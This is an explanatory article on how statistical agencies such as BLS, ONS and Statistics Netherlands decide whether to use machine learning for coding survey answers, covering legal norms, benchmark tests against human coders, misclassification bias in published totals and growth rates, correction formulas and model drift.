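# How government statistical agencies decide whether to adopt machine learning

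## What do statistical agencies do, and which rules bind their choice of methods?

Official statistics are figures, such as the inflation rate, the number of people in work or the count of workplace injuries, that a government body publishes for everyone's use under legal and professional rules. A statistical agency is a public body whose main task is to produce them. Examples include the UK's Office for National Statistics, Statistics Canada, Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) and, for the European Union, Eurostat. Staff at these agencies collect answers from people and firms, sort them into standard categories, fill the gaps and add up the results. Since about 2014 they have used machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, for parts of that work. Tax and benefits offices use similar software, but they are administrative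 agencies, which make decisions about individual people or firms.

### From one answer to a published figure

To count fork-lift truck drivers, a statistical agency starts with people's descriptions of their jobs, such as "I drive a fork-lift truck." The example comes from *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), through which national agencies pool their methods. The agency must assign each answer to a category before counting it. In the UK's 2010 list of occupations, fork-lift truck drivers have code 8222, crane drivers 8221, agricultural machinery drivers 8223, and drivers of mobile machines who fit nowhere else 8229. Assigning the code is called coding, and software that does it is called an autocoder. "I drive a fork-lift truck" is easy to code, but "I use fork-lift trucks in my job to load up lorries"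 is a little harder, because a warehouse worker might say the same.

Agencies describe the rest of the journey with a shared map, UNECE's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), which grew out of a model that Statistics New Zealand used. It has eight phases, from planning through collection, processing, analysis and publication to a final evaluation, and staff may loop back at any point. After coding, they look for contradictions, outliers and duplicate records. They correct values that seem wrong and estimate missing ones, which statisticians call editing and imputation. Then they calculate weights. If a respondent had one chance in a thousand of selection, that respondent stands for a thousand people, so 60 fork-lift drivers in such a sample become an estimate of 60,000 in the country. In symbols:

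estimated total = sum over the sample of yᵢ / πᵢ

Here πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if the person has code 8222 and 0 otherwise. Staff compare the result with earlier years and other sources, suppress or blur any detail that could identify somebody, and publish the figure with notes on how they made it.

Agencies can use machine learning at several of these points. Staff can train a model to code the answers, link records from different sources, flag suspicious values or fill gaps. Models can also turn satellite images into data and help with the estimate itself. Florian Dumpert of Destatis, in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (2025), places most of the successes so far in the processing phase. The gain there is mainly efficiency, because software takes over the routine cases, leaving staff to handle the difficult ones and check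 its output. Under UNECE's process model, agencies that use such methods may also need to give readers extra explanation alongside the figure.

### What a supervised model is

Most of these tools are supervised models. To build one, staff collect past answers that already have the right code to use as training data. A learning algorithm uses these to produce a model that assigns codes to new answers. The text usually needs preparation first. In UNECE's worked example, "I drive a bus." and "Driving Bus" both become "driv" and "bus" so that the algorithm can treat them as the same. Software then converts the words to numbers, because to a computer "chef" and "cook" are only two strings of four letters. Staff keep some coded answers out of the training data to test the model, because a model is usually more accurate on its training data than on new answers.

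A model normally gives a score with each answer. One common type, the random forest, consists of many small decision trees that each cast a vote. In the book's example, which sorts animals, 450 of 1,000 trees vote for "whale", 300 for "chicken", 150 for "dog" and 100 for "fish". The model's output is "whale" with a score of 0.45, although most of the trees voted for something else. The agency handles cases like this with a confidence threshold. It accepts any code with a score above, say, 0.8 without human review and sends the rest to a human coder. A higher threshold usually means fewer mistakes but more manual work.

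To see which mistakes a model makes, agencies need an expert-coded sample, which is a set of records that specialists have carefully classified. Comparing this sample with the model's output gives a confusion matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for 200 people.

| True occupation | Coded as crane driver | Coded as fork-lift driver | Coded as other machine driver | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
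| Crane driver | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Fork-lift driver | 2 | 90 | 8 | 100 |
| Other machine driver | 3 | 7 | 40 | 50 |
| Total coded | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

The correct codes lie on the diagonal and make up 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. A single percentage like that can mislead badly. UNECE gives the example of a bank where 90% of transactions are legitimate. A model that labels every transaction legitimate is right 90% of the time but catches no fraud.

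### Three norms and where they come from

A statistical agency needs more than a good test score to adopt a method. According to the same book, agencies "cannot simply use whichever technique that appears to work" and then switch when the results turn out wrong. The book's cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, a private project that estimated flu levels from web searches and went badly wrong.

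The agencies' rules have two main written sources. One is the UN's set of principles, which European statisticians adopted in 1991, the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The other is the European code, which dates from 2005. Its 16 principles, as summarised in Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), cover the agency as an institution, its processes and its output. The current text dates from November 2017, and its legal basis is Article 11 of the EU's statistics regulation, according to Statistics Austria's *European statistics code of practice*. Three norms in these texts matter most for the choice of a method.

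Reproducibility is the ability to obtain the same published result again from the stored data, code and model. Neither text lists it by name, but it follows from the duties in both to use sound methods and to tell the public what they are, because an office that cannot rerun its own calculation can only describe it from memory. Agencies also need reproducibility because they routinely recalculate old series when better data arrive. German agencies now explicitly include it among six binding quality dimensions for machine learning, alongside accuracy, robustness, explainability, timeliness and cost-effectiveness.

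Accountability means that a named official body answers for the result and can explain it to a court, an auditor, parliament or the person affected. Dumpert writes that in law the statistical office always acts, not the algorithm. Under the European code, the heads of statistical offices have sole responsibility for deciding on methods. If staff can neither follow nor document an essential step, courts cannot review it and parliament cannot supervise it, which in Germany conflicts with the constitution. Dumpert concludes that existing law and quality rules, if strictly applied, already cover the ethical risks of machine learning in German statistics, apart from its energy and water use. He therefore sees no need for German agencies to have a separate code of AI ethics. Statistics Canada, the UK Statistics Authority and UNECE have all written separate guidance.

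The public-data norms require agencies to make their figures and methods open to all. But agencies must keep microdata, the records about individual people and firms behind the figures, confidential and use them only for statistical purposes.

### The one-way rule

Under the second demand, individual records may in practice flow into a statistical agency but not back out to officials who could act on them. Agencies have been gaining access to more data, while officials have gained no comparable access to agencies' records. Statistical agencies already draw on tax and other administrative records, and an amendment of December 2024 lets European agencies request data from private companies when the data are strictly necessary and cannot be obtained any other way, according to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics*.

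The clearest statement of the rule is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), on West Germany's planned census. The Census Act required residents to answer questions about their homes, jobs, education and religious membership or face a fine. It also allowed municipalities to use some of the answers to check and correct their population registers. Many citizens objected, and the court suspended the census in April 1983 and ruled in December.

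The judges started from a right they called informational self-determination, under which each person may, in principle, decide on the disclosure and use of their own data. The state may limit this right through a clear and proportionate law. When an office collects data for taxes or benefits, the law must fix the purpose in advance and the office must keep to it. The court accepted that statistics cannot meet this requirement, because nobody knows beforehand which questions a census will help to answer. It asked instead for strict confidentiality, early deletion of names and addresses, and anonymous records as soon as possible. The court held that a law that also gives the records to administrators tries "to combine what is generally incompatible", because it keeps the exemption for statistics without the safeguards that justify it.

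Parliament had anticipated the objection, so the Act barred officials from using the register comparison to take measures against the person who had answered. The judges found this too weak, because registration offices had to share their data with other authorities and citizens could not foresee where their answers might end up. They also argued that people who fear their answers will be used against them may stop answering truthfully, which would make the statistics less accurate. The one-way rule therefore protects accuracy as well as privacy.

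The court struck down the three transfer clauses. It upheld the census questions, provided that parliament added safeguards, and it allowed researchers to receive records without names and addresses. The government held a modified census in 1987, according to *Stop the census! Badge*, a Deutschlandmuseum page on the protests.

Dumpert relies on this ruling when he writes that machine learning cannot create a "transparent citizen" in German official statistics, since the law already forbids the profiling that would be needed. His claim is about what is lawful, but machine learning makes it easier to link records, so the protection depends on agencies obeying the law and courts overseeing them.

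### Why statisticians distrusted models

Statistical agencies are cautious about machine learning partly because of their norms and partly because of a long dispute over how a sample can represent a population. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the founder of Statistics Norway, told his colleagues that a carefully chosen sample could replace a full count, but most did not believe him. By 1925 the International Statistical Institute had accepted sampling, but it left open whether to draw the sample at random or to pick one that resembled the country.

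The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani deliberately chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts whose averages on seven variables almost exactly matched the national averages. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that the same districts differed substantially from the country on other variables. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, adds that the matching was so laborious that the pair used large districts instead of Italy's 8,354 communes. A sample of the same share could have contained more than 1,200 communes.

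Neyman's remedy was to give every unit a known chance of selection and draw the sample at random. A statistician can then work out how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by considering all the samples the draw could have produced, without making assumptions about the population. The figure's validity rests on a procedure that outsiders can inspect. The historian Theodore Porter calls this kind of authority "mechanical objectivity", in which officials justify a result by the rules they followed rather than by personal judgement. That defence is attractive to an agency whose figures may affect money and votes.

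Morris Hansen and his colleagues at the US Census Bureau built the method into government practice, beginning with a one-in-twenty sample in the 1940 census. When Brewer visited in 1966, hoping to discuss what population models could add, Hansen interrupted him and said, "We don't need models". In 1970 Richard Royall argued that statisticians should instead model the population and draw their conclusions from the model. Hansen, Madow and Tepping replied in 1983 with a simulation in which a small error in the model caused an important bias in the estimate, as summarised in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling* (2022). Brewer notes that the error would have gone undetected by most standards. He also thinks the reply proved less than it seemed to, because a better balanced sample would have avoided the distortion. He would use both approaches together.

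Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, shares the worry about using models for large samples but points out that no agency can do without models. Random sampling cannot fill in the answers of people who refused or produce a figure for a small area where the survey reached almost nobody. Many agencies compromise by using a random sample to correct a model's predictions, so a poor model mostly just makes the estimates less precise.

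This limit matters for machine learning because the random draw determines who answers, but not what happens to the answers afterwards. In the formula for fork-lift drivers, anyone can check πᵢ against the sampling plan, but yᵢ depends on a coder, human or machine. The sampling guarantee never covered the work of the people an autocoder replaces, and people make errors at this end of the process too. A study of the 1950 US census found that differences between interviewers were a large source of error in figures for small areas. Partly for that reason, the Census Bureau introduced forms in 1960 that people filled in themselves and returned by mail.

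### The single record and the total

Dumpert argues that, for a statistical agency, a wrong job code for a particular person "is not critical" as long as the statistic meets its accuracy requirements. In the invented confusion matrix above, the model gave 25 of the 200 people the wrong code. Each wrong code is a record error, but the total error, the resulting mistake in the published figure, is zero for all three occupations. For example, the model missed ten fork-lift drivers but wrongly coded ten other people as fork-lift drivers, so the total for that occupation was still correct.

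Real errors seldom cancel exactly, and they would have to cancel within every group the agency reports on for all its figures to be right. Dumpert warns that an occupation with few examples in the training data may disappear from the model's output, a problem that is especially serious in tables that combine occupation with sex and region.

An administrative agency cannot use this defence even when the errors cancel. Suppose the middle column meant "check this person's benefit claim" and the middle row held the people whose claims needed checking. The number of checks would be exactly right, at 100, because the model would wrongly select ten people and miss ten others who needed checking. But each of the ten people checked without cause might wait longer for a payment, and the missed checks would not make up for that.

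## How did machine learning come to code survey answers?

Coding was the first part of statistical production in which agencies used machine learning on a large scale, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has documented its own adoption well. Each year its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects short accounts of workplace injuries from employers. In a typical account, a patient slipped while a nurse was helping with a wheelchair, and the nurse strained their lower back trying to catch the patient. BLS codes the occupation (registered nurse), the nature of the injury (strain), the part of the body (lower back), the event (overexertion in catching) and the source (the patient). Some cases need a sixth code for a secondary source. There are codes for about 800 occupations and 1,400 sources.

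Until survey year 2014, people assigned every code. The first round of coding took an estimated 25,000 hours a year for about 300,000 cases, or about five minutes each. Staff then spent many more hours finding and correcting errors.

Rules written to save this labour, such as "if the job title contains 'janitor', assign code 37-2011", miss many cases because job titles vary so much. The 2011 survey included 10,325 janitors and cleaners, whose employers used more than 2,000 different job titles for them, and over 80% of these workers had a title containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". Models that learn from past cases can handle this variety without anyone listing the titles. In a 1992 experiment on US census answers, Creecy and colleagues spent 192 person-months on a rule-based system and four on a machine learning system, and the machine learning system did better.

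### Two tests against human coders

Alexander Measure, an economist at BLS, ran the first test in 2014 and described it in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*. He took 261,000 coded cases from the 2011 survey, built models on 260,000 of them and kept 1,000 for the test. One of the best methods was logistic regression, which BLS later put into production. It gives every word or pair of words a weight for each possible code and adds up the weights of the words in a case, so that each code has a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

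probability of code k = exp(score of k) / sum over all codes j of exp(score of j)

Training finds the weights that best fit the past codes, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from memorising oddities.

To test human coders, Measure hid the original codes of the 1,000 test cases and gave each case to three trained coders, who could not look up earlier cases or consult each other. He then counted how often the coders and the models matched the original codes. Logistic regression was 13 points ahead of the coders on occupation and one to four points ahead on the other codes.

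That benchmark was flawed because some of the original codes were wrong, even though they had passed the bureau's normal review. The models had been trained on codes from the same process, so a model that repeated one of the bureau's habitual mistakes could be marked correct. Meanwhile, the coders had to work without some of their usual help.

Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, used a stricter benchmark. Three experts from different regions coded each of 1,000 cases from scratch, and specialists in the national office settled their disagreements. He used this sample to score the codes produced in 2011 by the full manual process, which included automated checks and state and national reviews. He also scored the logistic regression models then in use and a new neural network, a model that passes its input through several layers of learned calculations. The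 table gives the percentage of correct codes in both tests, but the 2014 and 2017 columns are not comparable because the benchmarks differ.

| Code | 2014: coders alone | 2014: logistic regression | 2017: manual process | 2017: logistic regression | 2017: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 64.4 | 77.5 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 75.4 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
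| Part of body | 80.0 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 47.6 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 56.5 | 57.8 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | – | – | 79.4 | – | 85.0 |

Even after several rounds of review, the manual process assigned the wrong code to nearly a third of occupations and nearly half of events. The neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process and 24% fewer than logistic regression, averaged over the codes.

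No model could eliminate all of the remaining error. Two experts coding the same case agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. If an employer writes "firefighter/paramedic", the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and nothing in the answer shows which to use. Only a different question or a different classification would resolve such cases. In these cases, a code counts as correct partly because it matches the choice of the panel that broke the tie.

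Both the neural network and the manual process also did much worse on rare jobs than the table's averages suggest. Measure calculated an F1 score for each code, which combines the share of cases given the code that truly belong to it with the share of cases belonging to it that received it. He then averaged these scores, giving every code equal weight, however rare. On occupation, the neural network averaged 56.0 and the manual process 46.4.

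In the broader categories that BLS data users often work with, the logistic regression models were slightly less accurate than the manual process on event (81.4% against 82.1%) and source (77.1% against 78.7%), though they were much more accurate on the detailed codes. When people got a detailed code wrong, they were more likely than the models to choose a neighbouring one. The neural network was more accurate than the manual process at both levels. All the test cases came from 2011, so the test could not show how accurate any of the models would be in later years.

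### From 26% to 92%, then down to 81%

BLS started using its models before the second test. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, it first used them only to review codes that people had assigned. For survey year 2014, the models assigned 26% of the codes for occupation, where they had their widest lead in the first test, and no other codes. They began coding nature of injury and part of body in 2015. In 2016 they began coding event and source, the two hardest, and assigned no more than a quarter of either.

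The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used logistic regression for this work through 2017. For 2018 it switched to a neural network that builds each word from its letters and reads the words in order, retaining information from earlier ones. Misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper" therefore matter less, and the network can distinguish "a man fell on a car" from "a car fell on a man", which contain the same words. It also learns all six codes together, which helps because they are related. By 2019 the model assigned about 85% of all codes, according to the agency's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

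In 2021 BLS moved to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its staff started with an open-source model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on injury cases. The transformer assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022. Oh reports the rising share but no accuracy figure for the transformer, so the best public evidence on quality is still the 2017 test of an earlier model.

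For 2023 the share fell 11 points to 81%. BLS had adopted a new version of its injury classification, so its staff had to translate the old training codes into new ones, and some cases did not map cleanly. In 2017, Measure had expected a change of classification to force BLS back to manual coding until it had enough newly coded cases, though he hoped that a neural network could carry over part of what it had learned. The actual drop was much milder than that.

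Systems without machine learning can also make errors when a classification changes. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adopted a new list of occupations in 2021, and its coding process mishandled the extra details that separate similar jobs, such as whether a financial accountant in a coal mine is "qualified". ONS announced the problem in July 2022, after about 18 months of affected data. ONS (2022) put 209 of the 412 detailed occupations in its highest category of potential impact, but found that the broad occupational groups barely changed. A smaller US case came to light in September 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) traced a false rise in one catch-all group of office workers to a planned change in coding procedures.

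### The controls BLS used

The main control is the confidence threshold, the probability above which staff use the model's code instead of the human one. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how to choose it. For each possible threshold between 0 and 100%, staff score the resulting mix of model and human codes against the expert-coded sample, and they look for the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

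This works because the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, so about 90% of the codes to which it gives a probability of 90% are right. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Scoring the mixture of model and human codes takes account of this, unlike the simpler rule of giving a person every case where the model's probability is below average human accuracy. Scoring the mixture also bases the threshold on quality, whereas an office trying only to save money would set it as low as it thought acceptable.

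Measure's other advice was to "move slowly" and to hold back a sample of cases for continual reassessment, so that staff would notice if the model got worse.

For survey year 2020, BLS staff coded by hand every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the illness was new and there were so many cases. A score threshold alone might not have been enough, since a model can give a high score to a case unlike anything in its training data. BLS later added the hand-coded COVID cases to the training data and began using the model to code such cases.

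BLS also considered showing coders the model's suggestions. In a study plan titled *Note to Reviewer*, Kaplan (2015) asked whether coders would accept suggested codes uncritically, or would distrust the computer even when it was more accurate than they were. She proposed an online experiment in which people coded 24 invented cases. Some would hear that the program was highly accurate and others that it might make mistakes. Automatically assigning codes that score above a threshold avoids part of this problem, because no one has to decide whether to trust them.

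BLS has found it harder to stay open about its models as they have improved. It published source code for its first neural network, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *soii_neural_autocoder* contains the code for "a close relative" of the production model. Anyone who wants to run it must supply their own training data, because US law keeps the employers' records confidential and reserves them for statistical purposes. Outsiders can therefore study the method but cannot reproduce the bureau's codes. In 2024 Oh described the further-trained transformer as not yet shareable outside BLS, and listed privacy protection among the next steps. He also warned that the original model had learned from unfiltered internet text and might have passed on biases that BLS still had to measure.

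### Why the UK office hesitated

ONS started from a stronger position than BLS. For the 2021 census, it built a rule-based tool that compares written answers with large indexes of known job titles and industries. The tool looks for an exact match first and then for a close one, using other details such as industry when the job title is ambiguous. It coded 65.3% of occupations and 52.7% of industries, and people coded most of the rest. ONS checked a 1% sample of the finished records and estimated quality at about 97% for both, above its targets of 89% and 88%. While the census was running, its specialists added 850 occupation entries and 2,400 industry entries to the indexes.

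The office's data science team tested whether logistic regression could do better, in the ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*. It used two measures. The match rate is the share of records that a tool codes without human help, and matched accuracy is the share of those codes that are right. If a tool codes 10 of 12 records and gets 4 of them right, its match rate is 83% and its matched accuracy is 40%. The results for occupation, in percent, were:

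| Data | Rules: match rate | Rules: matched accuracy | Model: match rate | Model: matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 census | 62 | 86 | 73 | 95 |
| Labour Force Survey | 59 | 84 | 70 | 96 |
| COVID-19 Infection Survey | 47 | 98 | 66 | 90 |
| Earnings survey | 56 | 87 | 67 | 87 |
| Survey of graduates | 45 | 77 | 48 | 81 |

The team also reported an "overall accuracy" on the census of 84% for the model and 53% for the rules, which overstates the gap. The model's figure includes its guesses on records below the threshold, while the rules' figure counts none of the records passed to people as correct. Multiplying the match rate by the accuracy on matched records gives about 69 correct automatic codes per 100 census records for the model and about 53 for the rules, so the model is still clearly better.

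The choice between the rule-based tool and the model is harder for the COVID-19 survey. ONS had turned off nearly all of the tool's approximate matching, so it coded few records but was almost always right. The tool left about one wrong code per 100 records, and the model left about seven. For users who need near-perfect codes, the team suggested raising the model's threshold to 0.9. On the census and the Labour Force Survey, that would give almost 100% accuracy while still coding about half the records.

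For the last three surveys in the table, the model was trained on census and Labour Force Survey answers, and its thresholds were less reliable. The team had aimed for 95% matched accuracy but got between 81% and 90%. The rules also did better than the model on one large occupation, book-keepers and payroll managers, finding 70% of them on the COVID-19 survey while the model found only 52%.

The team warned that a model tolerates random mistakes in its training data but will learn and repeat a systematic one. ONS did not yet have an expert-coded sample to rule this out for industry codes. It planned a further comparison, which would also cover the costs of maintaining each system, instead of switching. ONS later wrote, in its record for *Survey Assist*, a language-model tool still in testing, that the online version of its labour force survey uses an index-matching system for both jobs and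 industries.

### Survey answers and tax forms

The US Census Bureau has used an autocoder on the American Community Survey since 2012, two years before BLS had one. The survey collects more than two million descriptions of jobs and industries a year. The original autocoder combined a dictionary of phrases with logistic regression, and the bureau accepted its codes only if both the job and the industry scored at least 88%. About 70% of cases still went to clerks. According to *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026), the bureau replaced it in late 2025 with a language model that codes both items in 52% of cases, up from 28%.

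Such systems work partly because the survey questions are good, as a separate Census Bureau project showed. Beckhusen, Bryant and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, linked people's answers in the 2019 survey to the occupations they had entered on their 2018 income tax forms. They used BERT, an open-source language model, to choose among 565 occupation codes. Its choices matched the bureau's own codes, which come from its autocoder and from expert review, 81% of the time when it used the survey answers but only 42% of the time when it used the tax-form answers.

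The tax form has a single occupation field, while the survey also asks about duties. Hout, Grusky and Martin-Caughey (2025) add in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database* that the tax answers are much shorter, follow no standard and go through few checks. The tax agency does not use them for statistics, so it has had little reason to improve them. Some of the gap may also come from people who changed jobs between the two answers, rather than from model errors. Still, 42% is far too low for publishing detailed occupations. A model's accuracy on one data source is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, as ONS had also found when it moved its model between surveys.

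Beckhusen and colleagues list a fully coded occupation field as a benefit to the tax agency. Giving the agency those codes would test the one-way rule, because they would come from a model trained on confidential survey answers.

### Why coding came first

Coding was the most popular application among the 18 projects that an international group of statistical agencies ran in 2021, according to the ONS Data Science Campus' *How international collaboration is advancing machine learning in official statistics*. One reason is that agencies already had the training data. By 2017, BLS had 1.3 million coded cases, all produced in its normal work. The tools were also cheap. Measure's team trained its first systems in a few weeks with free software, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019).

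Experts can also usually check whether a survey answer has been coded correctly, and agencies could measure the old process in the same way as the new one. This was probably decisive for BLS. Its tests let the bureau show that leaving the work to people meant more errors, whereas without them it could easily have treated the manual codes as correct and the model as the risk. The ONS test compared two pieces of software and did not score the human coders, so it gave the office no similar evidence for switching.

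Agencies' norms were less of an obstacle to machine learning in coding survey answers than they would be in other work. A wrong code enters a statistic but isn't used to make decisions about the injured worker. The guarantee that comes from random sampling had never covered the work of human coders, so replacing them did not weaken it. An agency can also automate one code at a time, limit automation to easy cases, and return the work to human coders when something changes, as BLS did with COVID.

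An agency can return to manual coding only if it still has people who can do it. ONS debated at length whether it would lose its expertise if it relied on models and stopped maintaining its indexes. The team answered that experts could review the words to which the model gives the most weight and use them to update the indexes. This is practical with logistic regression, where each word has its own weight, but much harder with a transformer. BLS needed its coders again in 2023, when the share of codes that the model could not assign rose from 8% to 19%.

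## How do a classifier's mistakes change a published total?

In the invented table of machine drivers, the model was right on only 87.5% of records, yet its totals were exact because the mistakes cancelled out. A model that is right on more records can produce much less accurate totals. Suppose an agency has a list of 10,000 firms and wants to know how many run a webshop. The true number is 1,000. The agency's model finds 900 of them (90%) and wrongly adds 450 of the other 9,000 firms (5%), so it counts 1,350. The model is right on 94.5% of records, but its total is 35% too high.

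Statisticians call this misclassification bias. It arises here because 5% of the many firms without a webshop is far more than 10% of the few with one. For the mistakes to cancel, the model would have to wrongly add only about 1.1% of the firms without a webshop. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) points out that a longer list does not remove the bias. With ten million firms, the same model would count 1.35 million webshops instead of one million. The bias also depends on the base rate, the true share of firms that have the property. If a third of 10,000 firms had a webshop, this model would miss about 333 and wrongly add about 333, and its total would be right.

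In 2017, Statistics Netherlands had used machine learning to estimate what Europeans buy from webshops in other countries, and it wanted to publish a news article about the estimate. Quinten Meertens recalls in his thesis, *Misclassification bias in statistical learning*, that the Director-General read the draft and objected that "we are suggesting impeccability" when there must be some measurement error. Meertens looked for that error and found that misclassification had biased the estimate.

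### When a better model gives a worse total

Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, examined a Dutch model before and after retraining. The model classified about 980,000 police reports from 2016 by whether they involved cybercrime. Two people coded a random sample of 1,718 reports by hand and found 168 cybercrimes, or 9.8%. The basic model's performance varied across types of crime, so its developers retrained it separately for several types, after which its performance was more even. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model that Scholtus and van Delden added for comparison.

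| Model | Found, of 168 | Wrongly added, of 1,550 | Records right | Cybercrimes counted | Bias in the share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 133 | 33 | 96.0% | 166 | −0.12 |
| Retrained | 139 | 51 | 95.3% | 190 | +1.3 |
| Hypothetical | 136 | 14 | 97.3% | 150 | −1.0 |

The retrained model found more of the cybercrimes, but over the full set of reports it would overstate their number by about 12,500, while the basic model understated it by about 1,100. The hypothetical model misses fewer cybercrimes and makes fewer false additions than the basic model, so a developer who picks models by their accuracy on individual records would choose it, but its total is much worse. The basic model's total was close because its 35 misses happened to nearly balance its 33 false additions.

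This bias also affects averages. In the webshop example, a third of the firms the model counts as having a webshop don't have one. If firms with a webshop had an average turnover of €2 million and the others €0.5 million, the average for the firms the model counts would be €1.5 million. *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics* (Li, Scholtus and van Delden, 2024) covers such averages, for example mean income by level of education.

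### Correcting the count with the confusion matrix

The agency can remove the bias if it knows how often the model makes each mistake. Write *a* for the true share of webshop firms, *r* for the share of them that the model finds and *f* for the share of the others that it wrongly adds. The share *m* that the model counts is then

m = r × a + f × (1 − a)

and solving for the true share gives

a = (m − f) / (r − f) = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

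or 1,000 firms. Both *r* and *f* come from the confusion matrix of a random, human-checked test set.

The correction is less reliable when its denominator is small. If the agency's test set puts *f* at 0.06, one percentage point too high, the corrected share is 8.9% instead of 10%, which is tolerable. With a poor model that finds 60% of webshops and wrongly adds 40% of the others, the same error turns 10% into 5.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and researchers now use when one language model grades another's answers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies the formula to language models that sort the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The models recognised 538 of 692 members of the public and mistook 63 of 1,069 officials for members of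 the public, so their raw output understates how much the public speaks.

Another repair is to add up the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. If 100 firms each have a 10% chance of running a webshop, a model that labels each firm separately counts none, while the probabilities sum to ten. Scholtus and van Delden note that this removes the bias for many traditional models, such as logistic regression, as long as the model's assumptions hold. The agency then depends on those assumptions, and it cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether they hold.

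### Growth rates

Users of official statistics often care more about the change since last year than about the level, and a classifier's mistakes distort the change even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose the number of webshop firms rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The model now correctly identifies 990 of them and wrongly adds 445 of the remaining 8,900 firms. Its count rises from 1,350 to 1,435, which is growth of 6.3%, while the true growth is 10%.

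The reason is easier to see if the count is written as

count = 500 + 0.85 × true number

The model would count 500 firms as having a webshop even if none did. Because that 500 is in the total every year, every percentage change looks smaller than it is, so a true fall of 10% would also show up as a fall of 6.3%.

Scholtus and van Delden offer a more reassuring rule of thumb, that the bias in a growth rate is usually negligible. In the webshop example it would be about 0.03 percentage points. But they derive the rule by assuming that the true share is the same in both years, so it applies to categories that hardly change. It fails for a category that is growing fast, and fast growth is often why an agency built the model.

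Classification mistakes also add random noise. If the model made fresh, independent mistakes each year, the growth rate of webshops would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.4 percentage points. In practice, mistakes tend to repeat. *Evaluating the accuracy of growth rates in the presence of classification errors* (Scholtus, van Delden and Burger, 2019) studied the turnover of nine Dutch car-trade industries. The industry codes came from the business register, where people and firms make the errors rather than a model. Only 3 to 4% of registered codes change in a year, and Statistics Netherlands holds all of them fixed within a calendar year. The same misclassified firms are therefore in both quarters of a comparison, and much of the noise cancels.

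Their study also found that the bias is harder to estimate than the noise. A small audit sample cannot show how often each industry is confused with each of the others. When Scholtus and colleagues instead spread the errors evenly over the other industries, the standard errors of the growth rates remained mostly accurate, but the estimated biases became erratic for the smallest industries.

### Drift

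This section has so far assumed that the model's error rate is constant. Drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the truth, makes an unchanged model less accurate. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (De Boom and Reusens, 2023) lists several causes. A data supplier may add categories or change what a field means. A field may be the output of the supplier's model, which the supplier can update without telling anyone. Changes in society can also cause drift. For example, new webshops may describe themselves in words that were rare when the agency trained its model.

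Suppose the model now finds only 85% of webshop firms, while their true number remains 1,000. Its count is 850 plus 450, or 1,300, so the total seems to fall by 3.7%. Retraining can also produce a false trend. If the Dutch police figures had come from the basic model in one year and the retrained model in the next, cybercrime would have seemed to rise by about 14% even if the true amount had not changed.

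An agency that corrects this year's count with last year's error rates may still publish a wrong total. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares two such corrections, the confusion-matrix correction and the calibration estimator. The calibration estimator uses the old test set to find the share of firms with a webshop among those the model counted (66.7%) and among those it did not (1.2%), then applies both shares to the new counts. The table shows what each correction would give on average in the webshop example.

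| Situation | True number | Model's count | Confusion-matrix correction, old rates | Calibration estimator, old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True number rises | 1,100 | 1,435 | 1,100 | 1,056 |
| Model finds only 85% | 1,000 | 1,300 | 941 | 967 |

With a fresh random test set, the calibration estimator is always more precise than the confusion-matrix correction. Once the true share changes, the calibration estimator is biased towards last year's share, and a larger test set does not reduce that bias. The confusion-matrix correction still works when the share changes, provided that the model's error rates stay the same. Meertens and colleagues therefore advise against the calibration estimator for time series unless the agency makes new training and test data for every period. They prefer the calibration estimator, however, where the model is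 poor or the share hardly changes.

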